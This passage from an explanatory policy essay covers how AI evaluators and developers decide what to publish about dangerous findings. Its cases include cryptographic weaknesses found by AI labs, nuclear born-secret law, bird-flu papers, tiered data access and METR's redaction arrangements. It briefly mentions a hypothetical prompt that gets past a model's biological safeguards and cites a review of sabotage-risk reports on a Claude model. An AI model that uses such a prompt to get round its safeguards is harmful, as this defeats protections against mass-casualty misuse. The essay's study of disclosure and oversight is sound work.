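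The announcement also did some good. Eight large technology companies backed the NSA's advice, and Cloudflare said it would move all its products to the new standards by 2027. Organisations rarely rush an expensive replacement without a reason, and the government could not have given them one while keeping everything secret.

### Whether to pause the research

The US government may have tried to limit further discoveries as well as their publication. Faisal, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei (2026) reports a similar request from the Trump administration in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. Both accounts depend on unnamed sources. On 8 December, Barrett (2026)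 reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA was disputing the reports. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause.

OpenAI seems to have had similar worries. Faisal cites a report that its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography. Chen reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

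Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, opposes slowing the research. In her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, particularly if defenders need time to respond. But she argues that people trust cryptography because experts have tried for decades to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cite her argument in their statement, also have an interest in the research continuing.

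The argument for a pause is that no one can steal a discovery that hasn't been made. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. He also reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, completing the last steps and storing the results on a company's computers might be the most dangerous part of the work.

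How much a pause would help depends on how soon someone else would make the same discovery. Two companies separately found weaknesses in recent months, which suggests that others could too, though the companies don't say whether they found the same ones. If a rival is a few months behind, a pause gives defenders little extra time and leaves them less sure what to replace. A better compromise would be to keep searching for weaknesses under strict security, but stop once the evidence is strong enough to justify replacing an algorithm, before building a practical attack.

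### Proving when a finding was made

Secrecy makes it hard to check how a company behaved. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery. They could let people check some of the dates later by publishing a hash now.

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a document. The same document always gives the same code, but nobody can practically work backwards from the code to the document, or make a second document that gives the same code. A tiny change to the document produces a completely different hash. These are the first 16 of the 64 characters that SHA-256, a common hash function, gives for two sentences:

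| Sentence | Start of the hash |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb307d78094 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | ef537f25c895bfa7 |

Suppose the headteacher's testers write a report about the bell and publish the report's hash on 1 March. In April the school changes the password on the library computer, and the testers release the report. Anyone can calculate the report's hash and see that it matches the published one, so the testers must have written the report by 1 March.

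A short report needs extra protection because someone could guess its wording. A pupil who suspects the bell is flawed could hash "Anyone can ring the bell from the library computer" and look for a match. The testers can prevent this by adding a long random number to the report before hashing it, and keeping the number secret until they release the report. An AI company would need to do the same, because an attacker could quickly hash a sentence about every common algorithm.

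The hash doesn't prove that the finding is correct or that the testers didn't make it months earlier. The testers could also cheat by publishing hashes of four reports, each naming a different system as the weakest, and later releasing only the report that turned out to be right. To rule this out, they should eventually release the document behind every hash.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026), Anthropic published hashes of documents about software flaws that makers had not yet fixed, and promised to release the documents once disclosure was complete. The December statement contains no hash.

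A company might leave out a hash because publishing one reveals that it has a secret. This was no longer a concern on 5 December, but it would have been when the companies first found the weaknesses. A company could avoid the problem by publishing one hash every week, hashing a page of random text in weeks when it has found nothing. Readers would learn nothing from the hashes until the company released the documents.

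### When a time limit doesn't work

A 90-day deadline suits software that updates itself and that its maker can repair in weeks, but it would be a poor fit for the December weaknesses. Even if the 90 days had started with the joint statement, they would end on 5 March 2027. The two companies are moving their own systems unusually fast, but even they might not have finished by then.

Many organisations will take longer. Valsorda points out that a system for checking identities is secure only when it no longer accepts any vulnerable key, so one forgotten old device can leave the whole system insecure. Some devices can't be updated, so their flaws are as permanent as those in a downloaded AI model.

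Updating also does nothing for messages that someone has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple test. People have a problem if:

x + y > z

where x is how long the information must stay secret, y is how long it will take to replace the cryptography, and z is how long it will be before an attacker can break it. Suppose a hospital has to keep records secret for 30 years, needs three years to replace its cryptography, and attackers will be able to break the old kind in 10 years. An attacker who copies a record today can read it for the last 20 of those 30 years. Publishing the method early would make z smaller, and no later repair could get the copied records back.

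The danger varies widely with how long information must stay secret. Bellovin notes on SMBlog that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, whereas he doesn't much care whether someone can read his Amazon purchases by then. Testers who set a date for publishing a method should consider how long the most sensitive information must stay secret, as well as how soon most computers will have the fix.

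It would be better to publish weaknesses like these in stages. Defenders first need the names of the affected algorithms so that they know what to replace. The companies should withhold the method until few important systems still depend on those algorithms, and an independent reviewer should check at fixed intervals whether the reasons for secrecy still apply. The companies should also reconsider if another group publishes the method, because continued silence would then mostly keep defenders from learning what the companies know.

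Even then, some bitcoins will remain unprotected. Tsai quotes a report that, hours after the government's warning, the owners of four wallets inactive for nearly 17 years moved 50 bitcoins from each to a more secure type of address. They could do this because they still had the keys. If an owner has died or lost the key, nobody can move the money, however long the testers wait to publish.

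## What the law forbids, requires and allows to be published

The clearest case of a law that forbids publication is US law on nuclear weapons, which the US treats differently from every other subject in this field. Anthropic and OpenAI could decide how much to publish about the cryptographic weaknesses, though they consulted the US government first. They would have had much less choice if their models had worked out how to build a hydrogen bomb.

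### Nuclear secrets

Most American government secrets are secret because an official classified them, and officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets different rules for a category called Restricted Data, which Congress created in 1946. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category covers "all information concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons and the production of material such as plutonium.

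The definition applies no matter who produced the information, so a private citizen who works out a bomb design from library books has created Restricted Data. Lawyers call such information "born secret". It stays restricted until the government releases it, which CounselStack's *42 U.S.C. § 2162* allows only for data that can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security".

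This rule would apply to an AI benchmark with questions about bomb design. The answer key would be Restricted Data, and so might any transcript in which a model answered correctly. Testers without a security clearance couldn't be sure which answers were correct, and an official who told them would be disclosing secret information.

Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* argues that a court would probably hold a model liable for communicating Restricted Data even if it had pieced the data together from public sources. That may exaggerate the risk of prosecution, because the Act's criminal penalties for disclosure apply to people who intend to harm the US or help a foreign country, or have reason to believe the data will have that effect. But testers who had marked an answer as a working weapon design would find it hard to claim they saw no danger in publishing it.

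No similar rule covers biology or cryptography. This may be why the NSA reportedly asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research instead of ordering them to.

### The Progressive case

The government has tried to enforce the born-secret rule against a publisher, with poor results. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He used published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants, and had never had access to classified documents.

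The government sued, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, ordered the magazine not to publish. Eight years earlier the Supreme Court had let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought the bomb article was different because the Pentagon Papers concerned past events and because the Atomic Energy Act specifically allows courts to stop disclosures. He doubted anyone could build a bomb at home from the article, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner.

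His order lasted six months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article. The appeal court never ruled, so the case left open whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. *Born Secret* (1981), by DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, is a book about the case.

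The government could silence one magazine but not everyone who could repeat Morland's work. It also had to argue in court that the article was accurate enough to be dangerous, and in doing so it revealed to every foreign weapons programme that Morland was on the right track. An official who took a testing group to court over a benchmark would have the same problem. The government would do much better to see the results before anyone considers publishing them.

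### How the government tests models for nuclear knowledge

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which manages US nuclear weapons for the Department of Energy, does this by testing models itself. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), it began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top-secret environment. A presidential order from the same year, the *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, directed the Department of Energy to develop rapid, systematic tests of AI models for nuclear risks, some unclassified and others using Restricted Data.

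This arrangement solves the problem of the answer key, because the people who mark the answers already have clearance. But the public has learned very little about how well the models did. In *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, Anthropic describes a year of testing by NNSA staff but reports results for a classifier (a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless) instead of the models.

The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation is about weapons rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, then tested it on invented prompts, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. There were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier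 caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent.

Readers can work out the mix of prompts from these three figures. Since all the errors were missed harmful prompts:

share of harmful prompts = (1 − 0.962) ÷ (1 − 0.948) = 73 percent

If there were 300 prompts, only about 81 were harmless. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 81 harmless prompts could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 4 percent. Real users rarely ask about building weapons, so even a low rate could produce many more false alarms than correct ones. Anthropic found false alarms in real use when news from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. It could publish these results without helping an attacker because they don't show which conversations the classifier misses.

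Anthropic doesn't say in its article whether Claude could help someone design a weapon. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in nuclear safety, calls the company's promise that Claude won't help "security theater", according to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*. She argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Morland's article is a reason to doubt this, since he wrote it without access to secrets. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because the evidence they would need is classified.

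The NNSA could publish a little more without revealing anything sensitive. It could issue a short standard statement about every model it tests, giving the model's name, the test dates and whether the NNSA considers the model's safeguards adequate. It shouldn't say that a model produced an accurate design, because someone who had received the same design would then know it was correct.

Other government testing is just as hard to follow. In August 2026 the NSA had a leading role in a new voluntary US programme for testing AI models, but the agency's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Naming them would tell an attacker almost nothing, and would let customers know which developers had let the government test their models.

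### Export controls

Export controls can affect testers who never send anything abroad. US rules cover some technical information as well as goods, and showing controlled information to a foreign colleague in an American office can count as exporting it to that colleague's country. SecureBio says it gets legal advice to comply with these controls.

The main rules, which the Commerce Department runs, generally don't apply to unclassified information that anyone can read without restriction. A testing group might therefore need a licence to send its detailed methods privately to a virologist abroad, but not to post them on the internet. Because the rules make the more dangerous choice easier, the absence of a licence requirement isn't evidence that publication is safe. Testers who share restricted material with a trusted network should first find out where its members are and what citizenship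 they hold. Military technology has separate and stricter rules.

### Child-abuse material

Laws on child-abuse material can make it a crime to create or keep a test result, as well as to publish it. US federal law bans sexual images of children, including computer-generated ones that look real, and has no exemption for people who test AI models. A tester who asks an image generator for such a picture, hoping it will refuse, may therefore commit a crime if the generator produces one.

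This leaves developers unable to check directly whether their safeguards work. In November 2025 the British government proposed a law that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run such tests. Without authorisation, testers can send written requests to a model with its image generator disconnected and count how often it refuses, but this doesn't show what the full system would have produced.

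Written answers can also be illegal in some places. US law on abuse images doesn't cover text, although obscenity law may. Canada's law on child-abuse material covers some writing. An international evaluator such as MLCommons, which expects to name systems in this category eventually, has to check the law wherever its staff run the tests or store the transcripts.

### What developers have to publish

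Laws that require publication are much newer. The EU, California and New York each have rules for companies that develop the most advanced models.

The EU's AI Act sets general duties, and a code of practice gives developers one way to meet them. Independent experts prepared the code, and signing it is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the code, xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't listed as a signatory.

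California's SB 53 was the first US law of its kind, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendments aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

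The table compares the safety chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the text of the amended RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The EU dates come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

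| | EU code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | AI Act duties began on 2 August 2025 and enforcement on 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What developers publish about risk | A summary with high-level results and safeguards, if needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part | Same as California |
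| Grounds for leaving something out | Protecting safeguards, security or sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security or another law | Same as California |
| Duty to explain omissions | None | Describe and justify each redaction, as far as secrecy allows | Same as California |
| Who gets the full version | The EU's AI Office | No agency automatically, but the developer must keep it for five years | Same as California |
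| Who enforces it | The European Commission, under the AI Act | The state's Attorney General | The Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Largest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The American duties to publish risk assessments apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. None of the three regimes requires independent evaluators to publish anything, so a group like FAR.AI can keep its whole leaderboard private.

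The EU code protects some independent evaluators who want to publish. Companies that sign it promise to give enough of these evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. A company may not block or delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, or about six weeks, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, such as when disclosure would materially increase a serious risk. The exception is sensible, but the code doesn't say who decides when it applies, and the company has an obvious interest in that decision.

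All three regimes also tie the public report to a model's release. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December came from unreleased models, so the companies didn't yet have to publish a risk report on those models. Under SB 53, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using a model internally, normally every three months. New York will have a similar rule.

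The American laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They exclude risk from information a model provides if people can already get that information "in a substantially similar form" from another source. This exclusion resembles the test of what publication adds, but a developer could stretch it to cover a model that selects and organises facts from hundreds of published articles. A court would have to decide whether the model's answer was substantially similar to the articles.

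### One result under three laws

Suppose a large American developer that has signed the EU code plans to release a model in February 2027, when all three sets of rules will apply. In a trial, novices try to plan a biological attack. Ten percent produce a workable plan with a search engine, compared with 30 percent with the model when its safeguards are off and 11 percent when they are on. The uplift ratio is therefore 3 without safeguards and 1.1 with them. The testers also have 200 transcripts, 40 of which contain a dangerous plan, and a prompt that still gets past the safeguards.

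| Part of the result | Public summary under the EU code | EU AI Office | Public report in California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall conclusion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The two uplift ratios | Only if a high-level description needs them | Yes | Not clearly required |
| Transcripts | No | At least five, chosen at random | No |
| The prompt | No, because it would undermine the safeguards | Probably, as a limitation of the safeguards | No, on grounds of public safety |

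The public might learn only that the model gives novices substantial help without its safeguards and little with them. That would be enough to warn people, but not enough for other researchers to check the claim. None of the three sets of rules forbids publishing both ratios, and the developer should publish them because they would be of little use to an attacker.

The AI Office would get much more, because the developer has to give it all the relevant results, with a description of how the testers brought out the model's abilities and how the scores compare with people's. The random sample of five transcripts is a good check against a developer choosing only harmless ones. But with 40 dangerous transcripts out of 200, there is about a 68 percent chance that the sample contains at least one. The AI Office would then hold a plan for an attack and have to protect it as carefully as the developer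 does. The code allows for this by letting the office specify a secure channel for the report.

If the trial had been about nuclear weapons, the AI Office might have received less information. The code lets developers remove information when their countries' national security laws require it, and an American company can't send Restricted Data to the Office without its government's permission. European officials would then have to rely on the developer's conclusion or on tests that use harmless substitutes.

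In California, the developer would have to explain any redaction in its report. An explanation such as "we removed a prompt that defeats our biological safeguards" would reveal to attackers that such a prompt exists. The law requires an explanation only as far as the reasons for secrecy permit, so the developer could write instead that it had removed details of its safeguard tests to protect public safety.

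SB 53 gives cautious companies a reason to write less. It requires only summaries, so a developer can avoid having to justify redactions by leaving the transcripts and the ratios out of its summary. If it instead writes 100 pages and blacks out two, it has to justify those two.

The main limit on this is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer published only the ratio of 1.1 and said that the model lacked dangerous knowledge, it would take a legal risk, though the ban doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The fines would also be small relative to revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the largest fine for one violation would be $1 million in California (0.01 percent of revenue) and $300 million in the EU (3 percent).

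New York could close the gap, because the RAISE Act lets the new office consider additional requirements for reporting or publication. The office could require developers to list the main categories of detail they left out of a summary, even if they never wrote those details down in a longer version. It could also ask for scores with and without safeguards.

Europe and California each provide one of two useful safeguards. In Europe, the AI Office can check whether an omission was justified, but the public may never learn that the developer left anything out. Californians can read a reason for each redaction, but no official routinely sees the redacted text. Developers that operate in both places could combine the safeguards by telling the public what kind of material they removed and confirming that the AI Office has the full version.

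### Rules for hazardous biology research

The US also has policies on "dual-use research of concern", meaning life-science research whose results someone could misuse to do serious harm with little or no modification. Atanda and colleagues list six federal policies and guidance documents issued between 2012 and 2024. They report that the government's biosecurity advisers found the earlier policies covered only a small fraction of the relevant work.

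An executive order of 5 May 2025 required officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days, and paused federal funding for certain dangerous experiments in the meantime. The order mainly addressed experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. Testing a chatbot with questions about viruses doesn't change any pathogen, and the 2024 policy had only encouraged researchers to consider the risks of purely computational work.

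These policies also depend mostly on federal money. A university that breaks the rules can lose its grants, but that penalty doesn't affect a company that tests its own model at its own expense. The order called for a separate strategy on research without federal funding, and proposals for new laws wherever the government lacked the power to carry out that strategy. The order itself does not require privately funded AI evaluators to seek approval before publishing. The policies could apply to a laboratory trial that used AI to alter a dangerous virus, particularly if the laboratory received any government funding.

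## Restricting access and checking the decision

The US policies on hazardous biology research came partly from a dispute over two papers on bird flu. Advisers to the government wanted journals to publish the papers without the most dangerous details, much as an AI tester might publish a score without the prompts. The plan failed, largely because nobody had worked out how to get the details to the people who needed them.

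### The bird flu papers

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in the United States each altered the H5N1 virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could advise the government but not give orders, recommended that the journals print the general findings and leave out the mutations and detailed methods.

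In February 2012 a World Health Organization panel favoured publishing both papers in full because of their value to public health. After reading revised versions, the US board changed its advice in March, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both papers were published by the end of June, including the mutations. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) reports that Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist who was on the board, later told a workshop that the journals, the authors and the National Institutes of Health had not heeded the original advice.

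The original advice made sense only if scientists and health officials who needed details of the mutations could still get them. Somebody would have had to draw up a list of recipients, check who they were, send them the details securely and decide what they could pass on, but no organisation had that job. US export controls also made sharing harder, because the researchers might have needed licences to send unpublished details abroad.

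Even a good system might have failed to keep the details secret, because so many people needed them. If each recipient has a 1 percent chance of leaking the details, the chance of a leak is about 10 percent with 10 recipients and 87 percent with 200. Laboratories in dozens of countries watch for dangerous flu strains, so the number of recipients would be closer to 200 than to 10. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the same workshop that once anybody gets access to something, it's out of your control. He thought this made tiers very difficult to run.

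The advice also came late, three months after Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta. Imperiale now thinks publication is "way too late in the process" to stop anything, and that researchers should look for such problems before they begin, as RAND requires its own researchers to do using its forms.

### A second attempt at *Science*

Thirteen years later, *Science* published a paper without some of its data and software, but this time there was a way to request them. The paper came from the Paraphrase Project, which Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, began in 2023. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann wanted to know whether the programs that check DNA orders would recognise a poison after AI had redesigned it.

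At first, many of the screening programs missed redesigned versions of hazardous proteins. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the programs, tested 10,000 redesigned versions of a toxin and found that his program caught almost none of them, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*. The full study used more than 75,000 designs based on 72 hazardous proteins, and the programs didn't catch them consistently. After repairs, the programs caught an average of about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. Nobody made any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would be poisonous.

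Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published these results in October 2025, two years after the first tests. An official from the National Security Council had read an early version in 2023 and told Horvitz he probably didn't want to distribute it. The team first had the programs repaired, as security researchers do with software flaws, and then spent weeks discussing with government agencies and biosecurity experts what to say in public.

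Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the team decided whom to tell in the meantime. They reasoned that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to include. This is a good way to judge how much someone would learn from the secret, since a person who could repeat the experiment that quickly would learn very little. It doesn't show that the person can be trusted, which the team would still have had to consider separately.

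*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz wasn't surprised, since he wanted to prevent the wrong people from reproducing it. But the journal's objection was reasonable, because readers would have had to take the team's word that the checks failed and the repairs worked, and DNA companies were going to spend money based on both claims.

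The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, holds the withheld data and software in tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to the working software. Applicants must say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. Biosecurity experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes secrecy terms. IBBIS can release material more widely if it becomes less dangerous, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Horvitz says in WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* that no scientific publication had used this kind of arrangement before.

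The Frontier Model Forum's tiers specify which audience should see a document. The IBBIS scheme adds a place to apply, a way to vet applicants and money to keep the office open, all of which the bird flu plan lacked. Horvitz paid for an endowment, so applicants don't have to rely on a Microsoft employee still having the files in 10 years.

Tessa Alexanian, who co-wrote the paper, works at IBBIS, so IBBIS is not completely independent of it. A scientist who suspects that the repairs work less well than the paper claims has to ask IBBIS for the evidence. There is no sign that this has caused a problem, but requests from critics should go to reviewers who had no part in the study.

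Outsiders also need to know how IBBIS uses its power. Microsoft's account appeared four days after the paper, too early to include any record of requests. IBBIS could publish a yearly count of applications, approvals and refusals, along with the average wait, without revealing anything hazardous. Critics would have different concerns if it approved 38 of 40 requests than if it approved two.

Wrongful refusals matter because nearly all applicants are probably honest. James Diggans, head of policy and biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience, says the company has referred fewer than five orders to the police in 10 years. Suppose one in 1,000 applicants for a restricted file wants to misuse it, and reviewers catch 90 percent of bad applicants but wrongly refuse 5 percent of honest ones. For every 1,000 applications, they would turn away about 50 honest scientists and stop an average of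 0.9 attackers. That's worth it for a file that could help kill a million people, but not for one that could only help someone make a chatbot say something embarrassing.

The 50 wouldn't be a random selection either. A virologist at a famous university can quickly prove her affiliation, while one at a small hospital in a poor country may know nobody on the committee. At the National Academies workshop, Valda Vinson of *Science* suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design the rules.

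AI evaluators could copy much of this, but not the timetable. A developer often releases a model within weeks of the final tests, and readers need the model report at release. Evaluators would have to arrange the gatekeeper, the tiers and the application form before the test, so that afterwards they only have to decide where each file belongs.

### When the most cautious reviewer decides

Diggans, one of the paper's authors, told the workshop that reviewers' opinions varied widely with their own tolerance for risk. Those with the lowest tolerance could have outsized influence on the paper's contents, because the authors kept removing information until every reviewer was satisfied.

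Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which makes AI models of proteins, said outside experts agreed fairly easily when his company gave them structured criteria and told them to focus on concrete, immediate risks instead of imagined ones. A narrower question probably does produce more agreement, but some of that agreement may come from leaving out what people disagree about. Experts who considered only immediate risks in 2011 would have had no reason to discuss what bird flu researchers might do with the mutations 10 years later.

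The opposite problem arises when several groups hold the same secret and any one of them can publish it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. The least worried group makes the decision, and the others can't stop it even if most of them correctly think the secret is dangerous.

Suppose five teachers separately discover that anyone can ring the school bell from the library computer. Each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it would do no harm to mention it to pupils. The chance that at least one of them mentions it is:

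1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 percent

A single objection from one of Diggans's reviewers is enough to keep a finding from the public, even if the finding is safe. If each of five reviewers independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a safe finding, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will object. If they review each passage of a paper this way, a paper with 20 harmless passages will lose about eight of them on average.

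The five can do much better by voting, whichever way they tend to be wrong.

| Rule for five people, each wrong 10 percent of the time | They publish a harmful result | They withhold a safe result |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three must agree to publish | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four must agree to publish | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five must agree to publish | 0.001% | 41% |

The best rule depends on how much worse it is to publish a harmful result than to withhold a safe one. If harmful and safe results are equally common and both mistakes are equally bad, a simple majority is best. If publishing a harmful result is 100 times as bad as withholding a safe one, it's better to require four votes to publish. Even then, requiring all five would do about three times as much harm as requiring four, because it would block many more safe results while stopping few additional harmful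 ones.

These figures assume that the five make mistakes independently. Five virologists trained in the same laboratories may all overlook the same danger, so a panel should include people from different fields. Voting also can't help people who don't know about each other, and asking around to find who else has the information will reveal it to those who don't.

Something like the curse affects scientific journals. Imperiale warned the workshop about researchers who try one journal after another until one accepts their paper. If each journal has an 80 percent chance of refusing a hazardous paper, an author who tries five has a 67 percent chance of getting it accepted. An AI evaluator who disagrees with a reviewer can post the result online the same day. The panel's decision therefore has to bind everyone who took part in the test, and they should agree to that before they see the results.

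### Who may redact an evaluation

A developer is a poor choice for that panel when its own model is being tested. But it knows things the evaluators don't, such as which sentence would reveal how it trained the model, so most evaluators let the developer read a report before publication. Evaluators differ on what they then let the developer remove.

SecureBio gives developers the least power, since they can't make it hide bad findings. When it thinks disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that a company can't quote SecureBio out of context.

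SecureBio's rules follow AEF-1, a standard that it helped to write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems. The standard covers five subjects, and SecureBio explains how it meets each of them:

- **Access:** it asks for versions of a model without safeguards, and tells readers if its access was not good enough.
- **Conflicts of interest:** it discloses who paid, and accepts no payment that depends on the result.
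- **Independence:** it chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the wording.
- **Openness:** it reports which tests it ran, with which tools and settings, and what the model scored.
- **Sensitive information:** it says whether anything it withholds materially affects its conclusions.

The first and last of these help readers most when a report has gaps. A finding of no dangerous ability is much weaker evidence if the evaluator had only two days with a heavily filtered model, and disclosing the two-day limit doesn't help attackers.

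Developers don't have to accept such terms. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But both companies then sought significant control over publication, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to rivals, and discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring them from working at two companies at once.

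Anthropic and OpenAI each have a limited right to redact what their outside evaluators publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would give METR staff much the same access as its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require the six to redact certain sensitive findings. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

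| Evaluator | What the developer can do | What readers learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Point out confidential business information | Whether the redactions materially affect the conclusions |
| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any information that isn't public | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended significantly on it |
| Four groups at OpenAI | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay | The evaluators' own conclusions |

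METR published two reports about Anthropic on 5 November 2026, and they show how differently the same right can work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of mid-July, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. Anthropic didn't or couldn't remove this unwelcome finding. METR also described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

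The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

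The subject matter explains much of the difference. Evidence of how fast a company's research is going also reveals how it does that research, so almost any useful detail is also a trade secret. Tests of dangerous abilities should reveal fewer trade secrets. A rival could learn very little about how to build a better model from a virology test score, so a company that wanted to redact the score would need another reason.

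METR used another arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It wrote a private report for each participating company, the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report. This gives a company more power than a right to redact, because it can suppress a fact by not replying, whereas with a right to redact it has to object and give a reason.

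Evaluators can also check the redactions a company makes in its own reports, which gives readers at least one outside opinion on whether the redactions were justified. METR (2026) read the full version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic had given in public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that the public couldn't see and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

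A short list of what is missing from a report also helps. When a reader asked online about gaps in METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, who works at METR, named three: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato said none of them had affected the conclusions. METR could have included this answer, which was only a few lines long, in the original report.

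### Auditors who see everything

Some researchers want to make such access routine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits in which outside experts read a company's private records and interview its staff to check its safety claims. The public would get a summary or a redacted report. The company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report.

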